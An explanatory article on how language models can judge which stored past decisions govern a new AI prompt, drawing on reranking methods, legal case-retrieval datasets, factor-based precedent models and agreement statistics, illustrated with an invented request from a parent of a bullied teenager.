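# Language models as judges of which past cases govern a new prompt

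## How stored decisions are matched to a new prompt

Case-based guidance steers an AI system using decisions that people have already made. Alongside any written principles, the system keeps a case base, where each entry holds the facts of a past case and the decision someone reached on them (the recorded verdict). When a new prompt arrives, a search returns a handful of stored cases that look similar, called candidates. A language model, the relevance judge, then scores, ranks or selects candidates, and the ones it accepts become precedents. A stored case governs the new prompt when its verdict gives a reason to decide the new prompt the same way.

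Case-based reasoning, a classic branch of AI research, is much older than language models. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) lists its four usual steps: retrieve similar cases, reuse their solutions, revise those solutions to fit, and retain the new experience. Language models can attempt the first two steps on ordinary prose without a hand-built index.

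### Why use cases as well as principles

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026) distinguishes between guiding a model with clear rules and guiding it with good judgment applied in context, and says that rules are more transparent up front.

Written rules can become difficult when a model has to apply them. A University of Washington project page raises the questions of what "harmless" means for a chatbot in an online therapy setting and whether the same answer could be legal for some users and illegal for others. *Policy Maps* (2024) gives a more mundane example, in which someone writes a policy about medical questions, meaning only requests for medical advice, but the model applies it to anything related to medicine.

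In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the legal scholar Caputo (2026) explains why decided cases might help. A model told only to be just and fair interprets those words from its training data, in ways its developers may discover only by watching it behave. It can learn how the words apply from cases that people have decided justly and fairly, much as a lawyer who already knows the ordinary meaning of a statute's terms learns from case law how they apply. There is also a political argument for using cases, which is that people who would never agree on a principle can sometimes agree on how to handle a particular request.

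Caputo, who has since begun working with the Washington researchers, also concedes that a model reading cases still uses its own grasp of justice and fairness to work out what the cases have in common. Caputo therefore hopes only that examples will constrain the interpretation more than abstract words do. This fails if the judge chooses cases by its own values (value substitution). The Washington group wants cases to supplement written principles and has never proposed dropping the principles.

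### Building a case base

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed a process for filling a case base and tried it on requests for legal advice. OpenAI funded the work through a grant program on public input into AI, which gave $100,000 to each of 10 teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants (*Democratic inputs to AI grant program*, 2024).

The team began with 33 seed cases, many of them questions from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice. In one, the owner of a popular mobile game company asks what the legal strategy should include. The games are free but sell small extras, carry ads and collect user data, which the company sells.

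Twenty experts, mostly practicing lawyers in the US and UK, met in six online workshops in August 2023. They looked at each seed case next to five types of response an AI system might give: a content warning, a refusal, a general answer, a specific answer citing facts, and a follow-up question. They discussed which types would be appropriate and which details of the case swayed them. Feng and colleagues call those details key dimensions. For the game company, these included where it operates, whether minors play, what kind of data it collects, and whether its ad providers also collect data.

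GPT-4 then rewrote the seed cases along these dimensions. Asked for three variants of the case about ad providers, it wrote one in which the providers collect no data, one in which they collect data but keep it to themselves, and one in which they share it with the company. Near-identical cases like these are useful because they can show which fact changes the verdict.

Crowd workers supply the verdicts by rating each response from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same thing. They can also edit the model's variants, some of which are garbled. A recorded verdict gives more detail than "helped" or "declined" because it covers several possible responses to the same request.

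*Case Repositories* describes a process but reports no test of whether the finished case base improves a model's answers. OpenAI also noted that many of its grant teams found public opinion shifting frequently, even from day to day, so a crowd asked a month later might reach a different verdict. Later work still involves experts, but in a different role. *PolicyPad* (2025) is a system in which small groups that include mental health experts draft written policies and immediately try them out on scenarios.

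The Washington page left one piece for future work, which was how to determine the cases to retrieve when a prompt is new.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a parent says their 15-year-old is being bullied and asks for help secretly reading the child's private messages. The system has four decided cases to draw on, far fewer than a real system would have.

| Stored case | Request | Recorded verdict |
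|---|---|---|
| A | An employer wants to read an employee's messages | Declined |
| B | A parent wants controls on an 8-year-old's tablet | Helped |
| C | A parent wants to track a 16-year-old who threatens to run away | Helped with conditions |
| D | Someone wants to read a partner's messages in secret | Declined |

Case D has the most wording in common with the new prompt. Both are about reading messages, and both include the phrase "in secret". Case C is a request for tracking and doesn't mention messages. But like the new prompt, C involves a parent responsible for a minor of nearly the same age, and a danger to that teenager. D involves two adults, neither responsible for the other, and nothing suggests that anyone is at risk.

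D is still relevant, because secrecy and the privacy of messages are important facts, and a careful person might want to consider both cases. But D is a reason to decline and C is a reason to help with conditions, so whoever picks the precedents here largely decides the response.

### From search to decision

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, divide the work into retrieval, selection and decision.

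Retrieval usually relies on embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. Embedding distance is a measure of how far apart two of these vectors are. A common version is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

$$d(x, y) = 1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

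The distance is zero when the vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge. Software can compute the vectors of all stored cases in advance, so a new prompt requires only computing one more vector and quickly comparing it with the rest. Chen and Zhang kept the 15 nearest cases.

They acknowledge that this is a proxy. Lawyers search with indexes that specialists have built around the features that make a case usable, such as its jurisdiction or the circumstances of the dispute, and an online community has no such index. An embedding captures more than shared vocabulary, so a search for the parent's request might not rank D first, but it easily could, because a single score for overall similarity doesn't show which similarities matter. The relevance judge never gets to assess a case that the search leaves out, which is a reason to make the first search broad and leave strict filtering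 to the judge.

The judge compares the candidates with the new prompt and marks the ones that should count as precedents. Chen and Zhang ask it only whether a case is a good precedent, not why, which takes less effort than a full written argument. An auditor can still inspect the list of accepted cases.

In the last step, the selected verdicts either determine the decision or inform it. To determine it, the system can count them as votes and adopt the most common one. If the judge accepts all four invented cases, "declined" wins with two votes, against one each for "helped" and "helped with conditions", and the parent gets a refusal. If the judge accepts only C, the parent gets conditional help. If it accepts B and C, the vote is tied. Chen and Zhang break ties by embedding distance, the crude first measure, in favor of the verdict whose case is nearest.

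In the looser arrangement, a person or a model reads the precedents and then decides freely. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a current design of this kind, meant for refund desks and claims teams. The system places similar past decisions next to the written policy, which keeps the final authority. The person or model deciding can, at least in principle, overrule a badly chosen precedent, whereas a strict vote would count it regardless.

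### One at a time, in pairs or all at once

The relevance judge can take several forms that researchers developed for document search, where a fast first search fetches perhaps a hundred passages and a language model reorders them by relevance to the user's query.

A pointwise judge evaluates one candidate per call. *Zero-Shot Listwise Document Reranking with a Large Language Model* (2023) shows a typical prompt, which gives a passage and a query, asks whether the passage is relevant, and tells the model to answer true or false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "True". Fifteen candidates take 15 calls, which can all run at the same time. Chen and Zhang's judge works this way, with "relevant" and "not relevant" as the permitted answers.

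Ranking cases by such scores requires the scores to be calibrated, which is difficult for language models, as Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*. A 0.8 for case C in one call must mean the same as a 0.8 for case D in another.

Their remedy is to show the model two candidates and ask which is more relevant. Because a model's choice can depend on which text comes first (position bias), they put every pair to the model twice, with the order swapped. A candidate that wins both times earns a point. If the two answers conflict, each candidate gets half a point, so the final score is

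$$s_i = \text{wins}_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}_i$$

With 15 candidates there are 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs, and asking about each pair in both orders takes 210 calls. Sorting algorithms can use fewer calls because they don't need to compare every pair.

The easier question, comparing two passages at a time, gave better results with the models of 2023. On a standard passage-search test from 2020, an open model with 20 billion parameters scored 70.7 out of 100 for the quality of its top ten when it compared all pairs, and 65.4 when it judged each passage's relevance separately. GPT-4 scored 70.6 when it sorted whole lists. But the test used passages that answer a search query, and a stored case doesn't answer a new prompt in that sense, so these scores are weak evidence of how well any of these judges would choose between C and D.

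A listwise judge gets all the candidates together and returns them in order. *Found in the Middle* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the task with the query "what are shrews?" and three passages: one about cats that hunt shrews, one describing shrews in general, and one about how shrews find prey with their noses. The general description should come first and the passage about cats last. A single listwise pass over 15 candidates takes one model call.

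Early listwise judges were unreliable. Qin and colleagues report that models left out or repeated passages, refused the task, or ranked the same list differently when its order changed. Systems also often had to process long lists a few passages at a time, using a sliding window. Context windows have since grown, and Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) put 100 candidates into one prompt in *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models*.

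Their method is an example of a fourth form, setwise judging, in which the model picks from a set without having to order all of it. In each call the model names the best and worst candidates, and the software removes both before asking again about the rest. Ranking 100 candidates this way takes 50 calls, and ranking 15 would take seven. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) describes setwise prompting slightly differently, as asking for the subset of relevant documents, which is close to what choosing precedents requires.

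The number of calls is a poor guide to how much text the model has to process. If it compares all pairs of 15 cases in both orders, it reads each case 28 times, whereas it reads each case once in pointwise judging or a single listwise pass. Li and colleagues' 50-call method used about 255,000 tokens (word fragments) per query on average, because each call contains every remaining candidate. An older method needed 123 calls but only about 69,000 tokens, although it returned only the top ten.

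With 15 short cases, every form of judging takes little compute, and whether the judge can reject every case probably matters more. A pairwise judge asked to choose between A and B for the worried parent will pick one even if neither should govern, and a listwise judge will always rank some case first. A pointwise judge can reject every candidate, but when it sees only D, it can't determine that C fits better. A system could combine the two approaches by ranking the candidates together and then asking a yes-or-no question about each of the top few, but it would still need a rule for prompts that no stored case governs. In Chen and Zhang's version, if the judge rejects every candidate, the system uses the verdict of the nearest one, which for the parent's prompt could well be D.

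## What makes a stored case govern a new one

A stored case can be relevant to a new prompt in three ways. It can be topically similar, meaning that both are about the same subject. It can provide useful background by explaining a term or raising a point to consider. Or it can have precedent relevance, meaning that it governs the new prompt because its verdict is a reason to decide the same way.

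The invented parent from earlier wants to read a bullied 15-year-old's messages in secret. Case D, the request to read a partner's messages, is on nearly the same topic. If the case base also held a request to explain how encrypted messaging works, with the verdict "helped", that case would be useful background. It would not be a reason to help someone read a child's messages.

Legal research has the same problem. *Enhancing Legal Case Retrieval* (2024) gives an example in which the severity of an injury, not its location, decides whether a past case is relevant. A model can also judge relevance too literally. Ma, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Relevance Judgments in Legal Case Retrieval*, found that their model sometimes treated the theft of a car and the theft of a wallet as unrelated because the stolen objects were so different. *TriBench-Ko* (2026),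 a benchmark of judicial tasks, includes a task very close to judging relevance, in which the model has to tell the leading authorities in a set of retrieved cases from those that only look similar.

To test how well a language model judges which past cases govern a new one, researchers need pairs of cases already labeled for whether one bears on the other. Those labels have come mainly from legal experts and courts' own citations.

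### Grades from legal experts

*LeCaRD* (2021) introduced a Chinese dataset with 107 query cases and more than 43,000 candidates, all of them criminal cases. It also introduced new criteria for relevance because the older ones either didn't suit cases that don't cite each other or gave too little guidance for building later datasets.

The criteria separate material facts from legal facts. Material facts are what happened, including who was involved, the cause, the course and the outcome. Legal facts are the legal evaluation of those events. Ma and colleagues give the example of a man who has a long-running conflict with another man, finds a pretext to provoke him and beats him up, causing a "Level 2 minor injury". The pretext, the unprovoked assault and the grade of injury are material facts. The legal facts are arbitrary assault, causing minor injury to another person, and disrupting social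 order.

Experts then grade each pair of cases from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Material facts | Legal facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| 1 | Relevant | Not relevant |
| 2 | Not relevant | Relevant |
| 3 | Relevant | Relevant |

The grade is $m + 2l$, where $m$ is 1 if the material facts are relevant and 0 if they aren't, and $l$ is defined the same way for the legal facts. Legal character therefore counts for more than resemblance between the events. On a plausible reading, the partner's messages (case D) would get a 1 for the parent's request, because the events are similar but the relationship between the people is not. Case C, in which a parent wants to track a 16-year-old who threatens to run away, would get a 2.

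Even for Chinese criminal law, the scale covers only part of what makes cases similar. China's Supreme People's Court names three aspects of similarity: the basic facts, the focus of the dispute and the application of the law. Li, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *LeCaRDv2*, point out that the original criteria cover only the facts. For their larger successor dataset, with 800 queries, experts also grade how similar two cases are in the circumstances that affect sentencing, such as earlier convictions or surrender to the police, and in any procedural dispute, such as one over illegal evidence. The experts then give an overall grade, with no formula connecting it to the separate grades.

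More important for a case base, the judge can't tell from a high grade whether to follow the verdict. Li, Shao and colleagues note that two cases with similar basic facts may end in different sentences. The near-identical variants that Feng and colleagues generated for their case base are an extreme example. If an ad provider keeps user data to itself in one case and passes it on in another, the pair might well get a 3, although that one difference could reverse the verdict. A grade also doesn't record which fact it was based on, so Ma and colleagues had experts write out their reasoning for a set of examples.

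Experts also disagree about relevance. For LeCaRDv2, 41 specialists in criminal law graded the cases after several hours of training, with three assessing each task. Their Cohen's kappa for overall relevance was 0.519, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. That is respectable for a hard task, but it limits the precision of any measurement of a model against these labels, including those in the next section.

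### Citations by courts

A court's citations provide labels without the need for paid annotators. COLIEE, the Competition on Legal Information Extraction/Entailment, uses them for its case retrieval task, which draws mostly on decisions of the Federal Court of Canada. The organizers remove all references from a decision and ask systems to find the cases it cited. They call a case "noticed" if and only if the decision refers to it.

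Finding the past cases that a court cited is hard. The system in *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (Ngo, Le and colleagues, 2026) won that year's competition with an F1 score of 0.422, compared with 0.335 for the previous year's winner. F1 combines precision and recall. About 42% of the cases the system returned were ones the court had cited (precision), and it returned about 42% of all the cases the court had cited (recall).

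Part of the difficulty is that the first search misses relevant cases. One of the two embedding models that Ngo and colleagues used placed 44% of the cited cases in its top 10, 57% in its top 20 and 83% in its top 200. Keeping only 15 candidates, as Chen and Zhang do, would have lost about half the cited cases. Short prompts may be easier to match than court decisions, which run to thousands of words and cover several issues, but these results are still a reason to keep more than 15 candidates.

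Citations are also an imperfect sign of precedent relevance. A court may leave a governing case uncited, often because it has already cited another case for the same rule. *LegalPincite* (Rampisela, Olsen and Colavizza, 2026) provides data on this from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Two legal experts examined the top ten search results for each of a set of paragraphs from judgments. A result counted as relevant if both experts found that it contained the rule in the citing paragraph, either word for word or in a different or expanded version. In the part of the dataset with these annotations, 335 pairs of cases are relevant by the experts' labels, but the court's recorded citations include only 89 of them.

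That doesn't mean courts omit three quarters of the governing cases, because lawyers usually need only a few sources for a point, and the experts saw only the results of a search engine, which favors paragraphs that restate a rule in similar terms. But it does mean that the test can mark a judge wrong for choosing a good precedent. Rampisela and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, in which the people writing judgments search a legal database and cite whatever comes up first.

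Citation labels also reflect courts' citing habits. Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei (2026) describe another system for the 2026 competition in *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing*. They observe that cited cases are often related by legal function more than by shared wording. Yet using how often courts had already cited a candidate and how old it was raised the system's F1 slightly, from 29.4% to 31.2% on development data. Age helps predict citations because 82% of them go to cases between 1 and 15 years old. But a case's popularity and age have nothing to do with the facts of the dispute, and a model trained on such labels to judge which cases govern would learn to favor well-known ones.

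A cited case does not always govern, because courts also cite decisions to disagree with them. The labels in *Validate Your Authority* (2026), a benchmark on how later decisions treat earlier ones, include "Criticized by" and "Questioned by". A case may also govern only in part. The Bosman ruling, which concerned the free movement of labor, settled at least four separate legal issues, including when the court has jurisdiction and whether its decisions apply to the past. Someone can cite it on jurisdiction alone. COLIEE has a separate task in which a system gets a decision and a case already known to be relevant, and has to find the paragraph in that case from which the decision follows. The organizers note that many other paragraphs of the same case can be relevant without supporting the decision, which makes them background rather than precedent.

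A case base of AI prompts has no citation labels, because the crowd workers who rate responses don't cite anything. Chinese criminal courts don't either, so the LeCaRD teams turned to experts for labels.

### The same side of the decision boundary

A third definition is based only on outcomes. A stored case is relevant to a new prompt if a community would help with both requests or decline both.

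Defining a governing case by the decision it supports focuses on what matters in the end. Researchers can also test this definition by taking a case the community has already decided, hiding the verdict, and checking whether the judge's chosen precedents support that verdict.

But the definition is circular as an instruction to the judge. Nobody can tell which side of the line the parent's request is on without deciding the request, which is what the precedents were supposed to help with. The definition also admits too many cases. If the community would decline to help the parent, then every declined request in the case base is on the same side of the line, including requests for bomb recipes, which have no bearing on the parent's request. Yet it excludes near-identical requests with the opposite verdict, which are among the most informative cases. With more than two possible verdicts, there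 are several lines to draw.

Research on AI and law offers a way around the circularity. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) describes models in which each past decision records a preference for the reasons on one side over those on the other. A past decision constrains a new one if deciding the new case the other way would contradict that preference. That depends on the reasons in the two cases, and nobody has to know the right answer in advance.

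### Factors and distinctions

These models describe cases by factors, which are standard kinds of facts that each favor one side of a dispute. The best-known list comes from CATO, a system for US trade secret law. In a typical trade secret case, a company accuses another company or a former employee of taking confidential information. CATO has 13 factors that favor the plaintiff and 13 that favor the defendant. For example, one factor favors the plaintiff if it took security measures, and another favors the defendant if the plaintiff disclosed the information to outsiders.

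Factor definitions can be narrow. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) notes that CATO has one factor for information that someone *could* obtain by reverse engineering (taking a product apart to see how it works) and another for information that the defendant actually did obtain that way. A factor's absence generally doesn't favor the other side. Bench-Capon explains that a plaintiff may have taken some security measures but too few to count in its favor, so neither the factor for security measures nor the one for their absence applies.

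Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, state the model formally. A case is a set of factors $F$ together with an outcome $o$, which is the winning side, either $p$ for the plaintiff or $d$ for the defendant. Every factor $f$ has a side $s(f)$ that it favors. Let the new case have the factors $F_1$ and no outcome yet, and let the precedent have the factors $F_2$ and the outcome $o_2$. The distinctions between them are

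$$D = \{f \in F_2 \setminus F_1 : s(f) = o_2\} \;\cup\; \{f \in F_1 \setminus F_2 : s(f) \neq o_2\}$$

The first set contains factors that helped the precedent's winner but are missing from the new case. The second contains factors that favor the precedent's loser and are present only in the new case. Either way, the side that won the precedent has a weaker position in the new case.

Suppose the plaintiff won a precedent with the factors p1, p2 and d1, and the new case has only p1 and d1. The cases share p1 and d1, so neither is a distinction. The factor p2 is a distinction because it favored the winner and is missing from the new case. The new case adds no factors, so $D = \{p2\}$. The precedent shows that p1 and p2 together outweigh d1, but it doesn't show that p1 alone would have been enough.

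If the defendant had won the same precedent, d1 would have outweighed p1 and p2 together, so it should outweigh p1 alone even more clearly. The absence of p2 would still be a difference between the cases, but it would no longer count as a distinction. The judge therefore needs the precedent's outcome to identify which differences count, which complicates the later question of whether to show it the recorded verdict.

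When there are no distinctions between the stored case and the new one, the new case has every factor that favored the stored case's winner and no new factor for the loser. Deciding it the other way would contradict the precedent. A stored case that passes this strict test of being on the same side of the boundary governs the new case as firmly as the model allows.

Few pairs of real cases will pass this test. One way to relax it is to count only the factors the earlier decision relied on. Bench-Capon discusses a lawsuit over the recipe for Lynchburg Lemonade, which the plaintiff, Mason, won against the Jack Daniel distillery. Mason had taken security measures and had a unique product, but others could easily duplicate the recipe. If all of Mason's factors count, the case shows only that together they were enough to win. But in discussing whether the recipe was a secret, the court didn't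 mention uniqueness. Bench-Capon concludes that security measures alone outweighed the ease of copying, so the case can also govern disputes over products that aren't unique.

If a community's case base stores only ratings, as the one by Feng and colleagues mostly does, the judge has no record of which facts decided each case. It must either treat every missing factor as a distinction or guess. Recording a sentence of reasons with each verdict would let more cases govern new prompts and leave less for the judge to decide.

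### When a distinction is significant

Lawyers don't abandon a precedent over every distinction. They argue about whether it matters, and Zhang and colleagues turn this argument into rules.

The rules need a hierarchy above the factors. Each factor supports one or more broader concerns, such as whether the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret, and these concerns bear on the issues that decide the case. Each link is strong or weak, and a path is strong only if all its links are. A factor with a strong path to a concern gives it effective support. A factor with a weak path does too, unless an opposing factor in the same case blocks it by having a strong path to the same concern.

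A lawyer can emphasize a distinction if it effectively supports a concern that nothing in the other case effectively supports for the same side. The opponent can downplay it if the other case has a different factor that effectively supports the same concern for the same side. Both may be possible at once, because a factor can support several concerns. A distinction is significant when a lawyer can emphasize it and the opponent can't downplay it.

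In the small example, the significance of losing p2 depends on how p1 relates to it. If p1 effectively supports a concern that p2 also supports, the plaintiff can point to p1 to downplay the loss of p2, and the precedent still applies. If p1 and p2 have no concern or issue in common, nothing in the new case can replace p2, and the distinction is significant.

In Bench-Capon's fuller example, which uses invented cases, the defendant in the precedent obtained the information by deception and lost, and the defendant in the new case bribed an employee. Deception is a distinction because it is missing from the new case, but bribery is also an improper way of getting information, so it can stand in for deception. In CATO, such a substitution is more persuasive the closer the two factors are in the hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues' rules drop this gradation, so any shared concern or issue is enough.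 In their own example, a company without security measures lost the precedent. The new plaintiff also has none, but this time the former employee knew that the information was confidential. Nothing in the precedent supported the plaintiff on that point, so the distinction is significant and the earlier defeat shouldn't govern.

The parent's request fits this scheme fairly well, with helping and declining as the two sides. Case D, about the partner's messages, ended in a refusal. The new prompt adds responsibility for a minor and a danger to that minor, both of which favor helping. Case D had nothing comparable, so both distinctions are significant and D doesn't govern.

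Case C ended in conditional help. The new prompt lacks the threat of running away, but bullying also endangers the teenager and can replace it. It is harder to decide whether secretly reading messages is a significant new factor for declining. If the hierarchy has one broad concern called "privacy", tracking a teenager already involved it, and the distinction is easy to downplay. If the hierarchy has a separate concern for private conversations, the distinction is significant and C doesn't govern either. The result therefore depends a good deal on who writes the hierarchy, and a later section covers the dispute over what makes cases alike. The scheme also has only two sides, whereas "helped with conditions" is a third verdict. A system could handle that by asking about each possible response separately.

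### Testing language models on distinctions

In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a test of whether models can apply these rules. They generated pairs of cases from CATO's factors, with four factors in each case, and used a conventional program to compute the correct answers. The test had three tasks with 253 instances each. In the first, a model had to list all distinctions. In the second, it was given one distinction and had to identify its role in the argument, meaning whether lawyers could emphasize or downplay it. In the third, it had to find all the significant distinctions.

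All six models listed the distinctions perfectly, with 100% accuracy. The other tasks were much harder.

| Model | Role of one distinction | All significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.09% | 23.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.77% | 21.74% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 78.66% | 33.99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.08% | 22.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.82% | 11.46% |
| Qwen3-235B, non-thinking | 30.04% | 0.00% |

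The first five are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The last, a version of Qwen3 that answers directly, did far worse. Having a relevance judge reply with a single word to save money may therefore make its judgments much less accurate.

An accumulation of small errors can't fully explain the low scores in the last column. If GPT-5 assessed each distinction correctly 92% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get four out of four right about 72% of the time. With eight distinctions, the most that two four-factor cases can have, it would score about 52%, but it scored 23%. These estimates are rough because the instances differed between tasks, but the gap suggests that keeping track of the whole comparison is a separate difficulty.

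The scoring makes the results look worse for case selection than they are. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every significant distinction and no others, but a judge needs to find just one to reject a bad precedent. A model that found one of two would score zero and still correctly reject the precedent. False alarms are a bigger worry, because a relevance judge that raised one would throw out a case that might have governed. In one instance, gpt-oss-120b overlooked a path through the hierarchy, missed that the precedent already had support for the same issue, and wrongly called a distinction significant.

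All the models date from 2025. Newer ones are much stronger at long chains of reasoning and would probably do better, but no rerun on them seems to have been published. The inputs also make the test easier than real selection. The models received the factors as codes marked with the side they favor, along with a diagram of the hierarchy, so they never had to find a factor in a story. A relevance judge starts with ordinary prose, usually without a hierarchy, and has to recognize that a stolen car and a stolen wallet are both stolen property before it can compare the cases.

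The gap between the tasks suggests dividing the work. To give the single yes-or-no answer that Chen and Zhang ask for, a model has to find the distinctions, weigh each one and combine the results. A system could instead have the model list the distinctions, assess each in a separate call, and leave the combining to ordinary software. Zhang and colleagues didn't test such a system, but GPT-5's scores on the separate steps make it look more promising than asking for everything at once.

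## Agreement between models and expert assessors

The most direct test of a relevance judge is to give it pairs that experts have already labeled and count how often its labels match theirs. Suppose there are 100 pairs, each with a new prompt and a candidate past case. Experts mark 20 pairs as relevant, and the model marks 30, including 16 of the experts' 20.

| | Experts: relevant | Experts: not relevant | Total |
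|---|---|---|---|
| Model: relevant | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Model: not relevant | 4 | 66 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The model and the experts agree on 16 + 66 = 82 pairs, or 82%. That sounds good, but most pairs are irrelevant, so a model that picked 30 pairs at random would also agree with the experts most of the time. Both would accept a pair in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of cases and both would reject it in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, which makes 62% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with this chance agreement $p_e$:

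$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.82 - 0.62}{1 - 0.62} \approx 0.53$$

A kappa of 0.53 is moderate agreement by a common convention, yet the experts rejected 14 of the model's 30 picks. If a system counts the selected verdicts as votes, the rejected cases get almost as many votes as the good ones. Kappa doesn't show this because it combines wrong picks and missed cases into one number. Precision (16 of the model's 30 picks, or 53%) and recall (16 of the experts' 20, or 80%) measure these errors separately, so it is better to use both when choosing a relevance judge.

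### When relevant cases are rare

Kappa also depends heavily on how common relevant cases are. If the experts and the model each mark 50 of the 100 pairs as relevant and agree on 82, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. If each marks only 10, with one in common, they still agree on 82 pairs, but chance agreement is also 82%, so kappa is zero.

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can make good assessors look unreliable when nearly every item gets the same label. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked three senior law students whether each required step of a legal argument was present in a model's analysis. The students agreed 97% of the time, but their kappa was 0.14. Nearly every step was present, so they would have agreed almost as often by chance.

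Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for a better measure for the legal search products of Bloomberg Law. For skewed ratings they recommend a statistic called Gwet's AC2, along with rank correlations, which measure whether two assessors put items in the same order. AC2 estimates chance agreement differently. With only two labels, its estimate is

$$p_e = 2\pi(1 - \pi)$$

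where $\pi$ is the share of pairs marked relevant, averaged over the two assessors. This shrinks as relevant pairs become rare, so AC2 doesn't penalize assessors for agreeing on the common label.

That is a drawback for choosing precedents. In the example with one shared pick out of ten, AC2's chance agreement is 18% and its score is 0.78, although the model found only one of the ten relevant cases. Most candidates won't govern a new prompt, and a judge is useful only if it finds the few that do, so kappa's score of zero describes the result better. Pradhan and colleagues themselves consider kappa adequate for yes-or-no decisions.

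GPT-4o and the human assessors rated passages on a scale from 1 to 4 and gave the same rating 56% of the time. Kappa was 0.35 and AC2 was 0.78. Most of the gap between the two statistics probably comes from how they treat near misses rather than from skew in the ratings. Ordinary kappa counts a 3 against a 4 as a complete disagreement, whereas this version of AC2 gives it nearly full credit. Krippendorff's alpha, an older statistic that can also give credit for near misses, was 0.70 on the same ratings.

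LLaMA2-70B, an older open model, matched the human rating only 26% of the time, with a kappa of 0.07, but its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.68, higher than that of Claude Opus 3, which matched 40% of them. A model like LLaMA2-70B could sort candidates reasonably well, but it would be unreliable for a yes-or-no answer about any of them.

### How far experts agree with one another

Experts' labels are also uncertain. The criminal law specialists who graded LeCaRDv2 had a kappa of 0.519, even though Li and colleagues shuffled the candidates so that their order wouldn't influence the grades. They averaged three experts' grades to get the final label, which should be more stable than any one expert's grade. In *Legal Case Document Similarity* (2022), law experts in India rated the similarity of pairs of cases, and their scores had a correlation of 0.70.

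In *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026), four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts who help curate its collection of legal norms labeled 812 pairs of a search query and a document as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant. The auditors who judged a pair all chose the same label for 54% of the pairs, usually "irrelevant". They all chose "relevant" for only 8% of all pairs. For 18%, at least one auditor chose "relevant" and another "irrelevant".

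One query was "rules of procedure". The court has its own rules of procedure, its training institute has separate ones, and later acts have amended both. Whether an amendment to the institute's rules is relevant depends on what the person searching wanted, which the auditors had to guess. Fernandes and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to such differences of interpretation.

Disagreement among experts limits how high a model can score. Suppose half of all pairs are relevant, every pair has a right answer, and each expert finds it with probability $a$, independently of the others. The kappa between two experts is then $(2a - 1)^2$, while a judge that is always right gets a kappa of $2a - 1$ against a single expert. If the experts' kappa is 0.519, each of them is right 86% of the time, and the perfect judge scores only 0.72. The limit is higher when the model is compared with an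 average over several experts.

But the requests in a case base may not have one right answer. Reasonable people could disagree about whether case C, the request to track a 16-year-old, should govern the request to read a 15-year-old's messages. A model that always takes one side of such disagreements could have the same kappa as one that takes each side half the time, but the two would affect the community quite differently.

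### A staged judge for Chinese criminal cases

The clearest result on whole legal cases, though now mostly of historical interest, comes from Ma and colleagues. They had GPT-3.5 judge pairs of cases from LeCaRD, the Chinese dataset that grades material and legal facts separately. They suspected that asking the model directly about relevance would fail, so they split the task into stages modeled on how the experts work.

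Legal experts wrote out their reasoning for cases linked to 40 of the dataset's queries. For each new case, a keyword search found the two most similar of these worked examples to include in the prompt. The model then extracted the material facts from the case description and derived the legal facts from them. Finally, it compared the extracted facts of a pair of cases, again using expert examples of both relevant and irrelevant pairs.

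The model's kappa with the human labels was 0.67 for legal facts and 0.62 for material facts. Ma and colleagues think material facts are harder because many cases have several defendants, and it isn't obvious whose actions to compare with whose. They also tested the effect of removing each part of the method.

| Version | Legal facts | Material facts |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Random instead of similar examples | 0.58 | 0.45 |
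| No guidance for comparing | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| No guidance for extracting | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| No guidance for either | 0.26 | 0.19 |

Ma and colleagues write that removing the guidance for comparing has little effect on legal facts, but in their own results agreement fell from 0.67 to 0.38. Without either kind of guidance, the same model was only slightly better than chance, so most of the agreement came from the experts' instructions and examples. This suggests that a community with its own standards can use written examples to teach a model what the community considers relevant.

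These numbers may somewhat overstate agreement. The worked examples came from 40 of LeCaRD's 107 queries, so the test cases may resemble them more than a new prompt would. GPT-3.5's 0.67 also can't be compared directly with the LeCaRDv2 specialists' 0.519, because the specialists were giving an overall grade on a different dataset, a harder task than deciding whether one kind of fact is relevant.

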